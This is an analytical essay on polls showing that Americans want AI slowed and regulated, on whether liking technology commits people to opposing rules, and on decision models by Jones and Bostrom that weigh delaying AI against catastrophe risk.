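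It is unclear how answers to the long-running survey question on whether science is changing life too quickly have shifted since 2022. In September 2025, NORC at the University of Chicago asked 1,122 adults a version of the question, and only 29% agreed. NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025) compares this with 41% in 1998 and concludes that people have become more comfortable with the pace of change.

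The comparison has problems. The General Social Survey, the long-running study that supplied the older figure, seems to have asked that version only in 1988, when about 41% of those with an opinion agreed; its codebook entry, *scichng*, lists no other year. A fall from 47% in 2022 to 29% in 2025 would also be far larger than the series' previous record change between two surveys, which was 11 points. Nearly everyone in the 2025 survey answered online, without an interviewer to agree with, which may account for much of the difference. Even so, NORC's result gives no sign that the arrival of capable AI has made people more uneasy about science in general.

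Trust in science is also high outside the United States. In a 2020 survey for the Wellcome Trust, 88% of Americans trusted science at least somewhat, compared with an average of 94% across fifteen countries that spend heavily on research. The survey covered only trust, so it can't show whether people elsewhere combine trust with a wish for rules as often as Americans do.

### The pace of AI

People are much more uneasy about the pace of AI than about the pace of science. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, nearly twice the share who had said so of science in 2023. Only 2% said AI was advancing too slowly, compared with 15% for science. Unlike the science question, the AI question let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, but that would tend to lower the share who said AI was advancing too quickly.

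The Associated Press and NORC conducted the most recent poll, interviewing 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and most of the others were satisfied with the pace. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

Other pollsters have found about the same. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* at the end of May, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents said AI was advancing too quickly, and 1% of all respondents said too slowly. On a similar question three weeks earlier, 71% said too fast and 2% too slow. People who want AI to speed up are a small minority in all these polls, outnumbered eight to one in AP-NORC's and about thirty to one in Pew's.

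If Converse's account of belief systems is right, ordinary people should pick up opinions like this from elites. The industry's leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, shortly before AP-NORC's poll, but Pew had found nearly the same level of concern seven months earlier. Prominent researchers had been warning about AI since at least 2023, so the public may have learned from them before the chief executives spoke.

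As AI use has grown, so has the sense that it is moving too fast. About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and three in ten told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, while 5% said they hurt it. Yet the Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 9% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 52% were more concerned and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports rising use and worsening opinions. In its poll, published in March, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

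### Choosing between speed and safety

Ordinary survey questions let people support several goals without choosing between them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and about half of promoting innovation. At least about three in ten must therefore have rated both human control and innovation that highly, but a legislator can't tell from this which one they would give up if the two conflicted.

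Some polls make people choose between restraining AI and advancing it. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred to develop AI carefully to manage its risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Rutgers poll, 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. In May 2026, Fox News again found that most voters put the public interest ahead of innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

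These questions are a better test than a plain question about support because they mention a drawback of caution. But an accelerationist could object that they mention the wrong one. Andreessen's main argument is that delay kills people who would have been cured, whereas Fox News gave rivalry with China as the reason for speed and Rutgers gave innovation. Voters might answer differently if told that a year's delay could cause a hundred thousand deaths. A fair question would also have to include the harm a careless release could do, and nobody knows either number.

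The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) contains the most detailed set of forced choices. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 and asked them to choose between three policies, two at a time: mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI, no regulation, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

- Standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
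- Standards beat the ban by 66% to 21%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when standards were an option. Most of the people who chose the ban over no regulation therefore seem to have been objecting to the lack of rules. The institute found the same pattern with local data centers. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban it, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety standards.

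Another poll seems to show much more support for stopping AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, reported that nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. The AI Policy Institute's figures suggest that many of those who appear to want a stop would settle for standards.

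### Wording, sponsors and soft opinions

Both institutes want stricter oversight of AI, and the sponsor of a poll decides what to ask and how to describe the options. The AI Policy Institute's standards option mentioned guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to keep AI under human control. Under the no-regulation option, users would be responsible for any illegal activity. Respondents who had never thought about the subject learned from the question that AI might help someone make a bioweapon, just before they chose an option.

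To its credit, the institute tested how much its wording mattered by asking about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59%, for national security testing, to 78%, for standards over no regulation. A sponsor could therefore shift the result by up to 19 points without writing an obviously unfair question. But even the least popular version had 59% in favor and 23% opposed. Fox News and the Rutgers team, which have no obvious stake in stricter rules, found majorities of 80% and 59% for the cautious option in their own forced-choice questions, so sponsorship can't explain most of the public's caution.

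Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Pew and AP-NORC draw people at random from the population and invite them to join a panel. YouGov, the Rutgers team and the AI Policy Institute use opt-in panels of people who signed up for online surveys, then adjust the results to resemble the country. This usually works well enough for large majorities, but it can go wrong for smaller groups. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. Pew found the reverse age pattern when it asked about AI's effect on society, with 48% of adults under 30 expecting it to be negative, compared with 37% of those 50 and older. Annenberg and AP-NORC also found young people more worried. The questions differ, but opt-in panels have a known problem with young people who click through surveys without reading,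 so the random samples are probably the better guide.

The subject of a poll question can affect the answers as much as its wording. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about AI at the turn of April, 48% wanted it much more regulated and 27% somewhat more, for a total of 75%. A month earlier, 67% had wanted more regulation of technology companies. The results differed mainly in how strongly people felt, since only 31% had wanted the companies much more regulated.

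Most respondents have also spent little time on the details of AI policy. When an issue has low salience, meaning that people seldom think about it and care more about other issues, many form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question mentions. Converse thought that many survey answers were formed this way. The Rutgers team asked people to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, slightly worse than chance. Daily AI users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

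Annenberg's two surveys, about four months apart, give a rough idea of how stable people's opinions are. The correlation between earlier and later answers would be 1 if everyone kept the same relative position and 0 if the earlier answers were useless for predicting the later ones. It was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for building data centers nearby, so people hold real opinions on these questions, but many changed their answers. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the surveys. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance.

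The public's general wish for more regulation has therefore been steadier than its view of one concrete local question. It is also much clearer than its views on who should regulate. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states, and a third weren't sure. Fox News offered a longer list in December, and voters split nearly evenly, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Surprisingly, the industry came first among voters who mostly wanted it to be careful, which suggests that many people want somebody to check AI but haven't decided who.

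Answers about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, are similarly soft. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states make their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law. These results show little support for the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Andreessen Horowitz backed in 2025. But a network that asks for one federal standard in place of fifty state ones can truthfully say that many of these voters would accept it, provided Congress writes the standard.

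Nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But voters can call any number of issues urgent, and one who says this about AI rules may still choose a candidate because of the price of groceries.

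## Does liking technology commit a person to opposing regulation?

Many people who feel helped by technology also want more regulation of the companies that make it. An accelerationist can attribute this to inattention. If opinions about AI policy are as weakly held as the polls suggest, perhaps most people have never noticed that a rule that slows technology also slows something they like. On this explanation, people who thought their views through would end up closer to Andreessen.

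### How few people Converse found using an ideology

Converse based part of his case for loose ties between beliefs on 1956 interviews in which a national sample of Americans discussed the parties and candidates in their own words. He sorted the respondents into five levels by how they made their judgments.

| Level | Basis of the person's judgments | Share of adults | Share of voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
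| Ideologue | An abstract yardstick, nearly always liberal versus conservative | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Near-ideologue | Such a yardstick, mentioned in passing or poorly understood | 9% | 12% |
| Group interest | Which groups a party would help or hurt | 42% | 45% |
| Nature of the times | War, peace, boom or slump, or one narrow policy | 24% | 22% |
| No issue content | Party loyalty, a candidate's personality, or nothing much | 22.5% | 17.5% |

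One man told the interviewers that he was a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. But he also felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private businessmen. Converse thought he would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what Socialists were supposed to want. An accelerationist could similarly argue that a woman who calls herself pro-technology but wants the government to license AI would answer differently if the question mentioned what pro-technology people are supposed to want.

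People may have well-organized opinions but be bad at describing them, so Converse also looked at the opinions themselves. He compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample on seven issues, from federal help with jobs and housing to foreign aid. He used a coefficient based on pairs of people who disagree on two issues. It is 1 if the same person is always the more liberal one on both issues, and 0 if that happens only half the time. For domestic issues it averaged 0.53 among the candidates, so the same person was more liberal on both issues in about 76% of pairs. Among the public it averaged 0.23, or about 62% of pairs. Between domestic and foreign issues it averaged 0.25 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public. Some gaps were much wider. The coefficient for jobs and housing was 0.59 among the candidates, whose views on one were a good guide to their views on the other,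 and only 0.08 among the public.

Candidates for Congress are a high standard to compare the public against, because holding consistent positions is part of their job. Even so, knowing one opinion held by a member of the public would have helped only a little in predicting another.

### Changing one opinion and watching the others

A strong correlation between two opinions doesn't show that one depends on the other, since a person may have picked up both from the same party or newspaper. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested for such dependence by changing one opinion and checking whether the others changed too.

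Coppock and Green randomly assigned people to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. They ran the experiment on two online samples of the public (3,001 and 2,524 people) and on 2,181 Capitol Hill staffers, journalists, political professionals and finance workers, 97% of whom read the news at least daily. The pieces argued for paying for transport with user fees instead of tax subsidies, for a flat tax, for deregulating banks, and against the government's running of veterans' health care. All four shared the theme that governments waste money and get in the way of markets, which Andreessen would endorse. Everyone then answered four questions on each topic.

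Reading an article changed people's minds about its topic in 39 of 48 comparisons, and some of the change lasted a month. It changed their minds about a different topic in 9 of 144 comparisons, when about 7 would look significant by chance. On average, views on other topics moved 1.4% as much as views on the article's topic. For example, people who became convinced that the government fails veterans were no more opposed to regulating bankers.

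The elite sample behaved the same way, although its members' opinions on separate topics were more strongly correlated (0.22, against 0.06 and 0.00 in the public samples). Their opinions on other topics moved an estimated 6% as much as their opinions on the targeted one, but the data are compatible with anything from -26% to +26%. Some of these well-informed people may therefore have been adjusting their other opinions too.

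The elite may hold matching opinions because other people point out their contradictions, even if they don't adjust one opinion to fit another on their own. Coppock and Green tested the effect of pointing out contradictions on ordinary people. Between 24% and 30% of their respondents contradicted themselves, mostly by wanting a smaller government with fewer services but more federal spending on education. The survey pointed out the contradiction to a random half of them and then asked about five other kinds of spending. On a scale from −1 (cut everything) to +1 (increase everything), pointing it out lowered the average answer of those who wanted smaller government from 0.32 to 0.14 in one sample and from 0.23 to 0.08 in another. Coppock and Green suspect that party leaders, interest groups and commentators do this to politicians every day, while most voters hardly ever experience it, but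 they didn't test this on politicians.

The guess fits the accelerationists fairly well. They argue in public, before followers who know the doctrine, and Verdon has said that social media rewarded him for taking an extreme position. A retired teacher who likes her phone and wants companies to test AI can go years without hearing anyone object to that combination. Andreessen may also be an example of someone in the elite changing one opinion without changing a related one. By November 2026 his forecast of AI's effect on the economy had fallen a long way, but his opposition to regulation had not changed. He has other reasons for that opposition, but his claims may be less closely connected in his thinking than in his writing.

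Other experimenters have found that changing one opinion can change closely related ones. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, surveyed two samples of about 3,000 Americans and worked out which attitudes were most closely connected. When they then changed attitudes on terrorism, crime or banking, other attitudes changed too, typically more if they were closely connected to the targeted one. This is compatible with Coppock and Green's result, because the topics of the four articles had little in common except an abstract principle. Someone who learns that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice might well want stricter rules for AI tutors without changing her mind about wind turbines.

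Telling people that two subjects are connected doesn't seem to be enough to make a change of opinion on one carry over to the other. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, a write-up that its author decided not to try to publish, describes an experiment on 2,414 people. Some saw evidence about income inequality and others about social mobility, and some also read that experts think the two may be linked. The evidence changed opinions on its own subject but not clearly on the other, with or without the hint. When shown their answers on both subjects, most people called them consistent. The hint was mild compared with Coppock and Green's correction, which confronted people with something they had just said. An accelerationist who publishes good reasons probably can't rely on the public to draw the conclusion from them.

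### Knowing the package and declining it

A person whose opinions differ from those of her own side may not know what her side thinks, or she may know and disagree. To tell which, Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, asked 961 self-described liberals and conservatives for their own views. They also asked how much others on the participant's side would approve of a vote for a candidate with a certain position on each of 16 issues. They offered about half of the participants $2 for matching the most common answer on their side, to discourage them from projecting their own views.

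Nearly all liberals (96%) and conservatives (98%) departed from their side on at least one issue. On average, 37% of a liberal's departures and 39% of a conservative's were deliberate, meaning that the person knew what others on their side expected and disagreed. Most departures came from not knowing what their side expected, so Converse was largely right, but researchers who looked only at people's opinions would have counted the deliberate ones as ignorance too.

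Groenendyk and his co-authors also found that people learn a package of political positions partly to belong. When the researchers asked people what their side expected before asking what they thought themselves, people's own answers shifted toward those expectations by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The order made no clear difference for people who were neither liberal nor conservative.

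Hardly anyone outside a small circle identifies as an accelerationist, so few people belong to a group whose expected views on technology they could learn or defy. *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint* (Pollock, Lilie and Vittes, 1993) studied nuclear power, an issue technical enough that most people would struggle to connect it to their values on their own. Elites made the connection, the media passed it on, and the public came to see the issue in those terms. The people who followed politics most closely were also the most divided. Opinion on AI could develop the same way if politicians start treating views on model testing as a sign of loyalty.

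### The case that the public's view is coherent

Loose ties between people's opinions can explain why they feel no conflict in liking technology and wanting rules for it, but not why so many of them want the rules. A public with unconnected opinions could just as easily oppose them.

The rival explanation is that people approve of technology conditionally, and for good reasons. A woman who says that technology has helped her is summing up her opinions of many particular technologies, and in YouGov's ratings such opinions differ widely between computers and social media. Her opinion of a dangerous technology is based on the version she knows, which is regulated. She likes flying in aircraft that inspectors have checked, with licensed pilots. She can't test a pill herself, so she relies on other people's testing, which is part of what makes the pill valuable to her. She likes cars, and she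 also likes that other drivers have to pass a test and stop at red lights.

Liking aircraft and pills, which are subject to safety checks, doesn't give a person a reason to trust a new and possibly dangerous technology that arrives without such checks. If anything, it gives her a reason to ask for the same checks. Her views don't conflict, because she can like aircraft without giving up inspectors. Converse's example of a real conflict was that Americans who wanted the government to expand welfare services also tended to be the most insistent on cutting taxes, which works only if the government borrows the difference or cuts something else.

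Drivers still approved of cars after safety rules came in, which counts against the view that people who like a technology should want it left alone. An accelerationist could answer that people loved cars for decades before anyone required seat belts, so their approval can't have depended on the rules. People do adopt dangerous machines without waiting for the government, but early drivers accepted a death rate per mile more than ten times today's, and the rules are one of several reasons it fell.

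Converse could also object that the conditional explanation makes ordinary people sound much more thoughtful than they are. He considered whether people might have well-organized belief systems of their own that wouldn't show up in averages, but rejected the idea because many people's answers changed from one interview to the next, as if at random. Annenberg's respondents gave steadier answers about AI's effect on the country, but their interviews were only months apart, while Converse's covered years. The conditional explanation, however, requires only a simple rule of thumb, such as wanting somebody to check dangerous things first, which people can apply without knowing anything about AI policy.

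Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide some of the best evidence that people do apply a rule of this kind. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, about 56% to 44%, whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or war.

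Their other answers depended on the use. They had no clear preference between government and company control in the workplace, but wanted governments in charge of AI in policing and war. They modestly preferred international rules for the workplace and policing, and preferred them more strongly for war, where one country's weapons threaten others. People answering at random wouldn't make such sensible distinctions. People who thought AI risky or unpredictable leaned further toward safety, while being on the left or the right made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people organize their opinions around "identifiable evaluative principles".

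People preferred safety, but not overwhelmingly, and in China the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance. A warm reaction to the word "safety" would also produce a consistent preference across all three uses, so this is weaker evidence than the differences in who people thought should be in charge. The study also complicates Converse's picture of elites. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than others did, as an accelerationist might hope, but they were more in favor of putting governments in charge instead of technology companies.

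### Whether AI is an exception

AI might be the one technology that frightens people who would otherwise oppose regulating technology. It acts on its own, few people understand how it reaches its answers, and far more Americans think it is moving too fast than have recently said the same about science.

People's opinions of AI are connected to their opinions of technology in general. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes in many countries, reports that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology is the best predictor of whether people think well of AI, though the connection is weaker in some settings and may run the other way in one. Leaving out this belief made the study's model only slightly less accurate. The chance that the model would rank a random person who favors AI above a random person who doesn't fell by about two percentage points, partly because other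 answers contain some of the same information. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) also found that Americans' worries about AI were associated with their general trust in science and with whether they favored precaution or unrestricted innovation.

Two thirds of Americans also told YouGov that they wanted more regulation of technology companies in general, so the demand for rules extends beyond AI, although respondents may have had AI in mind. Fear of AI probably explains why demand for AI rules is so intense. That fear fits the conditional explanation, because someone who judges technologies one at a time will worry much more about some than others.

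### A test on German data

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) examined whether people who like AI tend to oppose regulating it. Using a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, they fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each answer to the other answers that help predict it. They then used the network to calculate how much of the variation in one answer is explained by another.

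Belief that AI will make everyday life easier accounted for about 50% of the variation in whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity. But 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI, and the same belief accounted for 0.0% of the variation in whether they did. Opinions on whether the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough accounted for more (33%), as did voting intention (13%) and having recently come across AI in the media (12%). Among people who saw AI at least partly as an opportunity, only their opinion of the EU rules was linked to wanting legal requirements.

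People who liked AI more tended to want gentler rules. Among people who strongly disagreed that AI would make life easier, 39% thought the EU rules weren't strict enough, compared with 26% of those who strongly agreed. But only 13% of those who strongly agreed called the rules too strict. Of all the people who called them too strict, 73% still wanted some legal requirements. Annenberg found a similar pattern in the United States, where optimists were less likely to want more regulation but rarely wanted less.

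Cremaschi and colleagues think that people are assessing policies on their merits, as the conditional explanation predicts. I would be more cautious, because only 23% of the sample had heard of the EU rules, while 92% had an opinion on how strict they were. Interviewers presumably described the rules first, but Converse would have suspected that many people made up an answer on the spot. The 0.0% is also partly due to the lack of variation to explain when 90% of people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The figure would also be about zero if people had never connected AI's benefits with AI rules. The study counts against the idea that liking AI turns people against regulating it, but it can't show whether they have thought about regulation.

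### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether people's approval of technology depends on regulation by asking them how they feel about air travel and prescription drugs, after asking a random half to imagine that the government had stopped inspecting aircraft and testing medicines. If approval depends on regulation, it should be much lower in that half, and the drop should be largest among people who want AI tested. If people judge technology and regulation separately, imagining a world without inspectors should hardly change their enthusiasm for flying. The question would need some disguise, since people who hear about missing inspections can guess that they are supposed to worry.

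Another experiment could teach people the doctrine. One group would read an article in praise of AI, another would read Andreessen's full argument that delay kills people and that anyone who likes technology should oppose what slows it, and a third would read an equally good argument for testing. The researchers would then use Groenendyk's method and pay participants to predict what a committed accelerationist would think, to see who had understood the doctrine. If loose ties are the whole explanation, people who understand Andreessen's argument should want fewer rules and still want fewer six months later. If approval is conditional, many of them will predict his views correctly but still disagree with him.

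A drop in support for AI rules straight after people read an article about AI wouldn't prove much, because Coppock and Green's articles nearly always moved opinion on their own topic. If readers also became more relaxed about rules for aircraft and drugs, which the article never mentioned, that would be a better sign that they had acquired a principle and not just an opinion about AI. But if the article shifted opinion on AI by 0.4 standard deviations and opinion on aircraft rules by a tenth as much, a comparison on a single question would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on aircraft rules. Averaging several questions would reduce the number needed.

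The measure of caution would also have to allow for mixed views. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a set of questions that does this reasonably well. It measures attitudes to slowing AI down separately from attitudes to banning its most advanced forms, and averages responses to three statements for each. One of the statements about slowing is worded in the opposite direction, which partly cancels out the answers of people who agree with everything.

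A panel that interviews the same people repeatedly could also use real events. If Congress passed a law requiring tests of advanced AI, researchers could track the views of people who had wanted such a law. If those people's approval of AI depends on checks, they should come to like it more once the law is working, even if the technology hasn't changed.

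## Does the duty to accelerate survive a count of the risks?

People can like technology without opposing regulation, but the accelerationist doctrine nearly commits its holders to opposing it. Andreessen's manifesto condemns any slowing of AI, however brief, and calls the deaths that faster AI would have prevented a form of murder. A day after it came out, Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end. If delaying AI sometimes saves more lives than it loses, then someone who cares about preventable deaths sometimes has a duty to delay. An accelerationist can avoid that conclusion by dismissing the risk, which would explain why Andreessen counts risk management among his enemies. Whether he needs to avoid it depends on how large the risk must be to justify a delay.

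### The break-even point

Suppose that delaying AI costs L lives, because cures arrive later, and that N people are alive. Suppose also that the delay gives researchers time to lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

cut in the chance of catastrophe > L / N

With 8 billion people alive, a delay that causes 5 million deaths breaks even if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by 0.0625 percentage points, or one chance in 1,600. If the delay causes 60 million deaths, roughly the number of people who die in a year, it has to cut that risk by 0.75 points, or about one chance in 133.

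The larger figure is close to the worst case for a one-year delay, since it assumes that AI would eventually prevent every death, including those from car crashes. Andreessen could fairly say that the figure doesn't depend on the cures coming quickly. If AI were going to end all deaths gradually over twenty years, delaying the whole process by a year would still cause a year's worth of extra deaths, spread over those two decades. But testing one model for three more months doesn't delay the whole process by three months, since biologists keep the models they already have.

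AI could also give people much longer lives, but this roughly cancels out of the comparison, because people who die during a delay and people killed in a catastrophe would both lose those extra centuries.

So far the formula counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and if they count, N grows by their number. Adding ten generations of 8 billion would lower the break-even cut in extinction risk for a one-year delay from 0.75 points to about 0.07. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes a 2013 estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that implies at least 10 million billion future lives. Counting that many would lower the break-even cut to less than a millionth of a percentage point.

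Some philosophers think that people who never exist lose nothing, and would leave the formula unchanged. Andreessen cannot easily take this view, because he counts a much larger future population among the benefits of growth.

The tiny thresholds can also support acceleration. If a millionth of a point of risk outweighs 60 million deaths, the answer depends almost entirely on whether the delay lowers or raises the total danger. An accelerationist who thinks delay makes disaster more likely would then have an even stronger reason to hurry.

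### How much risk is growth worth?

The formula includes lives but not wealth, the good that Andreessen puts first. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) builds a model that includes both. He supposes that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off. The problem is how many years to use AI before stopping.

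Judging by the risks they accept for money, Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, and the growth adds 10%, so the first year is worth it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with what they consume, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, since the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

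How soon they get there depends on how quickly extra income loses its value.

| What each doubling of income adds to well-being | Years of AI growth worth taking | Income at the end | Chance of extinction accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as the previous doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

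If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so people in all three rows should refuse to start.

Jones finds the first row hard to believe. If it were right, people should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite income. In the other two rows, well-being has a ceiling that even infinite income can't raise. In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once, on the day they adopt AI, and even infinite income justifies a risk of only about 7% in the second row and under 3% in the third.

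Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than money does. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable one-time risk with 10% growth would rise from about 5% to 29% in the second row, and from about 2% to 27% in the third. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, and Jones notes that they are "in the same units" as the risk. Giving more weight to the future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but it makes them accept risks above 90% if AI also halves the death rate for every later generation.

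Andreessen believes that everything good comes from growth. In this model, growth is a poor reason to risk extinction unless each doubling of income is worth as much as the last. His argument about preventable deaths is stronger.

Jones compares adopting AI with giving it up, and mentions that waiting until the risk is lower might be better than either. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. After he corrected a mistake in his code in August 2025, pausing was the best option under some settings of the model.

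### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing an AI far more capable than any human is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence acting in humanity's interests could cure aging. He deliberately considers only people alive now.

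His first model offers two choices, launching immediately or never. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy whenever the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. This fits the break-even formula, since never launching is a delay in which everyone now alive dies, so L equals N.

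Most people who want more testing don't want to rule out superintelligence forever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. The answers below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
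| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, researchers need little time to reduce it, and if it doesn't fall at all, waiting achieves nothing.

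In a more elaborate model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes best just after a superintelligence exists and before anyone releases it, because researchers can then study the real system. He recommends moving fast until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, he would base the length of the pause on their results.

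This paper gives the manifesto little support, though readers on both sides treated it as accelerationist. Bostrom leaves out future people and assumes that AI could cure aging. He still recommends waiting in most of the cases in that table, including many delays that would be mass murder by Andreessen's standard.

Bostrom also makes the waits too short by assuming, for simplicity, that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years. Only about 0.8% of people actually die in a given year, because most people are young and deaths are concentrated in old age. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and all years of life count equally, his formula recommends waiting about eight months. With the actual death rate, it recommends about eleven years. That is slightly too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate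 as they age, but the difference is still large.

### The replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, called the paper a shock. He objects that it leaves out future people and never mentions consent. If you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he suspects they would question your sanity before they named a number. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes that risk.

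Other critics made related points in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit noted that existing people want more than years of healthy life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a model that counts only their own years ignores this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, compared the paper's outlook to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to survive, and called that goal "deeply sociopathic". He added that earlier generations reasoning the same way would have staked humanity on very slim chances of immortality.

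Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the outlook as a complete ethics and was working out what one part of a complicated morality implies. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist, and pointed out how little they spend on the distant future. Another commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question about human extinction didn't rate it as uniquely bad. Habryka replied that nearly any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy.

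Habryka has the stronger argument on public policy. People can care much less about the year 3000 than about their parents and still refuse to risk the end of humanity for a longer life. But his point doesn't refute the arithmetic. A 70-year-old with cancer still gains from an early launch, and her healthy granddaughter gains from a later one. Binder (2021) had reached a similar result with a smaller model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

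Several commenters asked why anyone should bet on superintelligence when ordinary medical research, or AI built only for medicine, might extend lives with far less danger. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far.

### What accelerationists can answer

Some accelerationists reply that the risk figures are worthless. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, criticize the prediction in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They argue that the prediction rests on parables, makes no testable claims about the AI systems people actually use, and is "more theology than science". They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office, which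 is possible but which nobody has a reason to believe. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of AI catastrophe with the work of John Graunt, who used London's parish death records in 1662 to find that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, a figure that anyone with the same records could check.

This is a good criticism of people who claim to know that the risk is 95%, or 10%. But someone who says that a year's delay can't be worthwhile is also estimating the risk, because he is claiming that the year would cut it by less than 0.75 points. He has no historical records to base that on either. The number of lives that faster AI would save is also a guess, and the murder charge depends on it. If nobody can know these numbers, nobody can know that slowing AI kills more people than it saves.

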